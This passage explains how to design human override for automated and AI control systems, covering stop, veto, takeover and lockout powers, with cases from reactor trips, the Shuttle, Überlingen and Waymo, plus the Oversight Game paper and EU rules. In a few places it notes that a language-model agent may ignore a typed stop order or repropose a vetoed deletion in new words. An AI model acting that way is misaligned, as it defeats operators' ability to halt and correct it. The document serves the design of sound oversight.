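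An agent also needs a fallback that can handle unfinished work. Suppose an agent is moving a database in three steps: copying the data, sending new requests to the copy, and deleting the original. If the agent fails during the first step, a simple script can discard the copy. If it fails during the second, the script can send requests back to the original, provided the system has kept the original up to date. After the third step, the script can't do this because the original is gone. The switch should therefore check the copy before the deletion starts, and keep the original if the check fails or doesn't finish in time.

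## Human override

The 86 °C switch protects the vessel from overheating, but not from dangers its designers left out, such as a leaking pipe or a fire beside the pump. A person in the plant may notice these in time to override the replicas, which means to stop, veto or replace their decision.

### Four powers

A person may have the power to stop the replicas, veto a single action, take over, or lock the replicas out. The table shows one reasonable way to arrange each. The veto example uses an agent that deletes storage volumes instead of the pump, because the pump's speed changes every second, too often for anyone to veto.

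| Power | Who holds it | People needed | Where the order enters | What follows | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone near the vessel | One | At the pump, after the voter | Full flow | Two people check the cause, then restart |
| Veto | Operator on duty | One | At a gate between the voter and the storage system | The volume stays | The agent never lost it |
| Take over | Trained operator | One | At a selector between the voter and the pump | The operator's speed, within fixed limits | The operator turns the selector back |
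| Lock out | Shift supervisor | One to lock, two to unlock | At the network switch and the service that issues credentials | Fallback or manual control | Two people unlock after an investigation |

The stop button has to disconnect the replicas and set the pump to full flow, because cutting the pump's power would remove the cooling. Stopping an agent that is halfway through moving a database also requires starting the script that deals with unfinished work.

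When an agent proposes deleting a storage volume and an operator can veto it, the system needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. If the deletion goes ahead unless someone objects, the volume is lost when the operator is asleep. Waiting for approval keeps the volume safe, but waiting for approval to open a relief valve could let the vessel burst. The veto should also cover the volume, not just the command, because otherwise the agent can propose the same deletion again in different words.

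Taking over requires that only one source can command the pump at a time. A two-position selector ensures this, but a screen that lets both the operator and the voter set the speed does not. If the operator is running the pump at 80% and the replicas propose 55%, the speed should change gradually when the operator hands control back.

A lockout goes further than a stop by keeping the replicas from regaining control. Stopped replicas may still hold passwords, and a careless restart puts them back in charge. Maintenance crews have long used a physical version, in which each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch that isolates a machine, and nobody can restore the power until every worker has removed theirs.

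### Why the order should bypass the replicas

It would be simple to send the stop order to the four replicas and let the voter pass on their agreement to the pump. The argument against this has four premises:

1. People mainly need an override when the replicas or the voter are wrong.
2. A component that is wrong about the plant may also mishandle the order. A crashed voter ignores it, a Byzantine replica may acknowledge it and carry on, and a language model may treat it as one more piece of text to weigh against its task.
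3. An order that has to pass through a component takes effect only if that component handles it correctly.
4. The order can reach the pump by another route at reasonable cost.

The first three premises imply that an override passing through the replicas or the voter is least reliable when people most need it. The fourth implies that designers can avoid this problem.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Four replicas that tolerate one Byzantine fault will still carry out a stop order if one of them ignores it. But when only one replica is faulty, the vote already protects the pump, so the operator has little reason to intervene. The override matters most when a quorum is wrong. Replicas that choose bad speeds above 95 °C might still obey a stop order, but the operator can't know in advance whether they will and has no time to find out.

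If the voter freezes on one day in 1,000 and leaves the pump at its last speed, a stop command sent through the voter fails on each of those days. If the command instead has a separate wire that fails one time in 1,000, the chance that the voter and the wire both fail on a given day is about one in a million, provided they share no cause of failure, such as a power supply.

The fourth premise is weaker for a takeover, because a bypass also removes useful checks. An operator who means to type 60% may type 6%. The operator's setting should therefore bypass the replicas and their voter but still pass through a simple check, such as the automatic switch at 86 °C. A stop needs no such check, because full flow is safe whoever orders it.

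The operator's information has to be independent too. If the replicas share a false temperature and the control room shows the same figure, nobody will press the button. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published this guidance in December 2025 for operational technology, the computers that run physical plant.

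Typing "stop" into a language-model agent's conversation only asks it to stop, and the agent may not comply. The equivalent of a stop switch on its own wire is an account that the agent cannot alter, which an operator can use to revoke the agent's credentials and block its network traffic.

### Reactor trips and the Shuttle's backup

Nuclear plants have this kind of separate route. A switch in the control room lets an operator trip the reactor, shutting it down at once by dropping the control rods. In a common arrangement, the switch is wired to the circuit breakers that power the rods' magnets, so the order bypasses the measuring channels and the logic that counts their votes. The US engineering standard IEEE 603 requires manual initiation to depend on a minimum of equipment.

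An incident at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey showed why it is valuable for a manual override to use a separate route from the automatic system. On 25 February 1983, both trip breakers failed to open after an automatic signal. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Generic Letter 83-28. The automatic signal cut the voltage to a part in each breaker that should then have opened it, but the parts stuck. The manual switch also energised a second coil in each breaker, which opened it. Both routes still relied on the breakers themselves, so neither would have worked if the breakers had jammed completely.

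The Space Shuttle's crew could switch from the four voting computers to the fifth, the backup. The commander and the pilot each had a button for this on their hand controller. One press by either of them gave the fifth computer command and blocked the outputs of the other four, without requiring their agreement. During ascent and re-entry the crew could not in practice switch back. No crew ever made the switch in flight.

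The backup was not fully independent of the main computers. It used the same kind of hardware and followed their data traffic so that it would be ready to take over, which meant that a fault in them could affect it before anyone switched to it. On 10 April 1981, a timing error in the main computers kept the backup from synchronising with them, and NASA postponed the first Shuttle launch by two days. John Garman, who worked on the software, described the error in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981).

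### Stops pressed by mistake or by an intruder

A stop that is easy to trigger is also easy to misuse. A visitor may lean on the button, a nervous operator may press it too soon, and an intruder may press it to ruin a batch.

Requiring two people to agree would prevent most unneeded stops, but it would also block some that the plant needs. Suppose each of two operators independently has a 10% chance of being unable to respond in time. A needed stop then fails 1% of the time if either operator can stop the replicas, and 19% of the time if both must agree. If the plant has a safe state, it is usually better to risk losing a batch to an unneeded stop than to risk missing a needed one.

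A better way to meet the objection is to make the system easy to stop and hard to restart. The stop button locks in when pressed, and releasing it doesn't restart the replicas. Someone first has to find out why it was pressed, and a second person has to confirm that the replicas can return to service. Requiring two people also keeps an intruder who has stolen one person's credentials from undoing a stop.

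Designers can then require more than one key only for actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as disabling the 86 °C switch or deleting every backup. If an intruder has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, the chance of stealing two is 0.25%, as long as the thefts are independent. One convincing email sent to both key holders could expose both keys, which would be a common-mode fault.

The guarded restart prolongs the effect of a malicious stop. An intruder who can send a remote stop every hour can keep the plant idle. Each remote key should therefore identify its holder, so that the supervisor can cancel it, while the physical button beside the vessel always keeps working.

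A system with no safe state, such as an aircraft in flight, can't have a button that simply switches off its computers. The safeguards on a stop order should also depend on how many machines it affects. One passenger should be able to stop one robotaxi, but stopping every robotaxi in a city could block ambulances, so that order should require approval from more than one person and a plan for where the cars will go.

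### Opposite orders over Überlingen

An override can also fail because it conflicts with another instruction. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives a detailed history of the accident.

Both aircraft had a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device that detects nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. A booklet available from the aviation safety site SKYbrary explains how two of these devices coordinate:

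1. Before choosing a direction, each device checks whether it has received a message about the other's choice.
2. If it has, it normally picks the opposite direction. If not, it chooses from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.
3. It then sends its own choice to the other aircraft, and repeats the message once a second.
4. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher radio address reverses its choice.

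The last step is a fixed tie-break, so the devices don't need to negotiate. The devices coordinated correctly over Überlingen and gave complementary instructions, but an air traffic controller in Zurich had already told the Tupolev to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
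| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the device's instruction was to climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft were therefore descending when they collided.

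The controller was working alone at two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone line. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on radar and called Zurich three times, but couldn't get through.

According to the FAA, investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own training. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above the device's, while the Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow the device. The manufacturer's guide called the device a backup to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean the controller had priority. DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk* reports that, even after the accident, European officials believed the rules obliged pilots to obey the device, while Russian officials expected them to weigh both instructions and decide.

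According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow the device whatever the controller says, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, adopted clearer rules to this effect in March 2003, and they applied from that November. US rules also forbid controllers from giving a crew contrary instructions once it reports that it is following the device. The controller's duty to keep that aircraft separated from others lapses when the manoeuvre begins and resumes when, for example, the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude.

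This rule puts an automatic instruction above a human order because the devices had better information for this particular decision. They exchanged messages every second and coordinated both aircraft, while the controller had warned only one crew about the conflict and didn't know what instructions the devices had given. Human override was still possible, because the pilots were flying the aircraft and could refuse an instruction that would, for example, lead them into a mountain.

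The crews were in more danger following different authorities than they would have been if both had followed the same one. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed their devices, and probably also if both had ignored them, because the Boeing would then have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

Engineers also changed the device to account for pilots who break the rule. Version 7.1, published in 2008, detects when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one pilot has disobeyed, and can then reverse its instruction to the other pilot.

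The pump needs a similar ranking. Suppose an operator takes over and sets the pump to 20%, but the vessel reaches 86 °C and the automatic switch signals for full flow. A sensible rule is that the pump runs at the higher speed unless two people disable the switch. They might have to, for instance if a burst pipe is flooding the plant with coolant.

### How quickly people respond

The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would reach the required rate of climb or descent within five seconds. The Boeing's crew responded in the standard way and had been warned 14 seconds earlier, but they took about 12 seconds to reach that rate.

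The pump leaves less time than that. The automatic switch has to act at 86 °C because it reads the thermometer once a second. If a person had to notice the problem and act within five seconds, the calculation would become

100 − 2 × (6 + 5) = 78

With 12 seconds it gives 64 °C. The vessel normally runs at about 80 °C, so the operator would have to intervene before anything was wrong. A human stop can't replace the automatic switch here, but it is useful against slower problems, such as a leak or a batch that is going wrong at a normal temperature.

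Operators pay less attention when a system is usually right. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss whatever the AI misses, and may lose the skills to run the equipment by hand. False alarms make inattention worse by distracting operators and adding to their workload. Under the 1-out-of-4 rule described earlier, an operator would see about 14 false shutdowns for each real danger, and would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

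Approving proposals has the same weakness. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes a day and one change a month is harmful. An operator who takes 20 seconds to review each one spends more than an hour a day on approvals and sees about 6,000 harmless changes for every harmful one. The operator may find it even harder to object if the display adds "all four replicas agree", although replicas often share mistakes.

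Managers can measure how well such an operator checks proposals by occasionally inserting known bad ones, blocking them further along the path, and counting how many the operator catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the scans.

### Waymo's power cut

Even attentive people can't help if too many machines need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak and that Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

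The cars had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car could request confirmation before crossing, and the power cut produced a surge of requests. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

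The company's account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose ten people each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 30 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars rarely wait. If a power cut raises this to 50, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait ten minutes.

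Planners who staff for an average day assume that cars need help independently of one another. The power cut made many cars need help with the same problem at once, much as a shared gap in training causes replicas to make the same error. Hiring enough people for the worst hour would leave most of them idle on all other days.

Waymo decided to reduce the number of confirmation requests instead. It said it had introduced the checks out of caution during early deployment. It also said it would now give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how often those checks caught a mistake, a figure Waymo hasn't published.

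Another option is to ask a person once for each cause. One person could confirm that a district has lost power and approve the four-way-stop rule for every car there, leaving staff free for unusual cases such as a police officer directing traffic. A wrong answer would then affect the whole district, so this decision might need a second person's approval. Designers must also decide what a car does while it waits. Stopping in a traffic lane protects its passengers briefly but isn't safe for the street, so a car that has waited a minute should probably look for somewhere to park.

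### When an agent should ask

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use a game between an agent and a person to study how much risk justifies asking the person a question. At each step, the agent chooses to act alone ("play") or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can approve the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

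In the main version, the agent and the person share one score, which falls when the system takes an unsafe action, when the agent asks and when the person oversees. The table uses the penalties from one of the paper's experiments, 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. It also uses an assumed one in ten chance that the agent's next action is unsafe.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
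|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2, so they are worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or one in 250. This assumes the person always prevents the harm.

The table also shows how the arrangement can go wrong. If the person has stopped paying attention, asking only lowers the score, so the agent does better to act alone. The person likewise does better to trust the agent if it never asks, because overseeing it then only lowers the score. Neither can improve the score by changing alone, although both would gain a great deal by changing together. An agent and a person who learn separately could get stuck in this situation.

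Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the person can't lose when the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking. They assume that each side's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and that a side's own choices can't affect its private part. Any gain the agent makes by acting alone must therefore come from the shared part, and the person gains the same amount from it. They also assume that fewer questions never reduce the person's private part, so the person's total can't fall.

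The result follows almost directly when the person and the AI have the same reward, and it weakens when their rewards differ. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ at every step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4, which is 20 times the reward lost to one question and its review.

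In practice, the training did not get stuck. In a simulated grid with lava that the original agent had never seen, the agent and a simulated person learned to cross without touching the lava, and each intervened in about 28% of steps. The simulated person didn't know the way to the goal and just picked a random action that avoided the lava. A harder test used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

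The "human" in the harder test was a second copy of the same language model. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. The simulated overseer never got tired, and its review always led to a safe next step. Each question also added the same burden however many others were waiting, whereas in San Francisco the burden of each further question grew with the length of the queue.

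By design, the model also gives the person no way to stop an agent that doesn't ask. It can help decide when an agent should seek advice, but it can't replace a stop button. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related game with the same restriction, in which each side knows something the other doesn't. In that game, though, overseeing doesn't reduce the person's payoff until the agent asks, so the person has no reason to stop being available.

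### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these powers compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

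Article 14 covers stopping, vetoing and replacing a decision, but it doesn't specify where the human's order enters the signal path. A stop command that passed through the replicas could therefore meet the wording and still fail when needed. The article requires two people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

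Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, but doesn't specify a number of replicas or a voting rule.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as those in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

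The joint guidance of December 2025 is voluntary but more specific about industrial plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also recommend:

- a failsafe that returns each process to conventional automation or manual control
- emergency procedures that explain how to bypass or replace the AI system
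- contracts that let the operator, not the supplier, disable AI features
- a separate identity for the AI system in the logs, which would also make it easier to lock out

The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Under this advice, an agent could suggest maintenance dates, but four language models should not vote on when to trip a reactor.

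Emergency-stop standards are the oldest and most exact of these rules. ISO 13850, the international standard for machinery, requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function. Resetting the button may permit a restart but must not itself restart the machine. A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

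Both methods end with the power off, which suits a saw, but cutting power to a cooling pump can let the vessel overheat. ISO 13850 also requires that the stop create no additional hazard, so the designer of the cooling plant can't just fit a standard button to the pump's power supply. The plant needs a button that disconnects the replicas and leaves the pump at full flow. If the pump itself can injure someone, the plant also needs a separate way to cut the pump's power, with another source of cooling ready before the vessel overheats.
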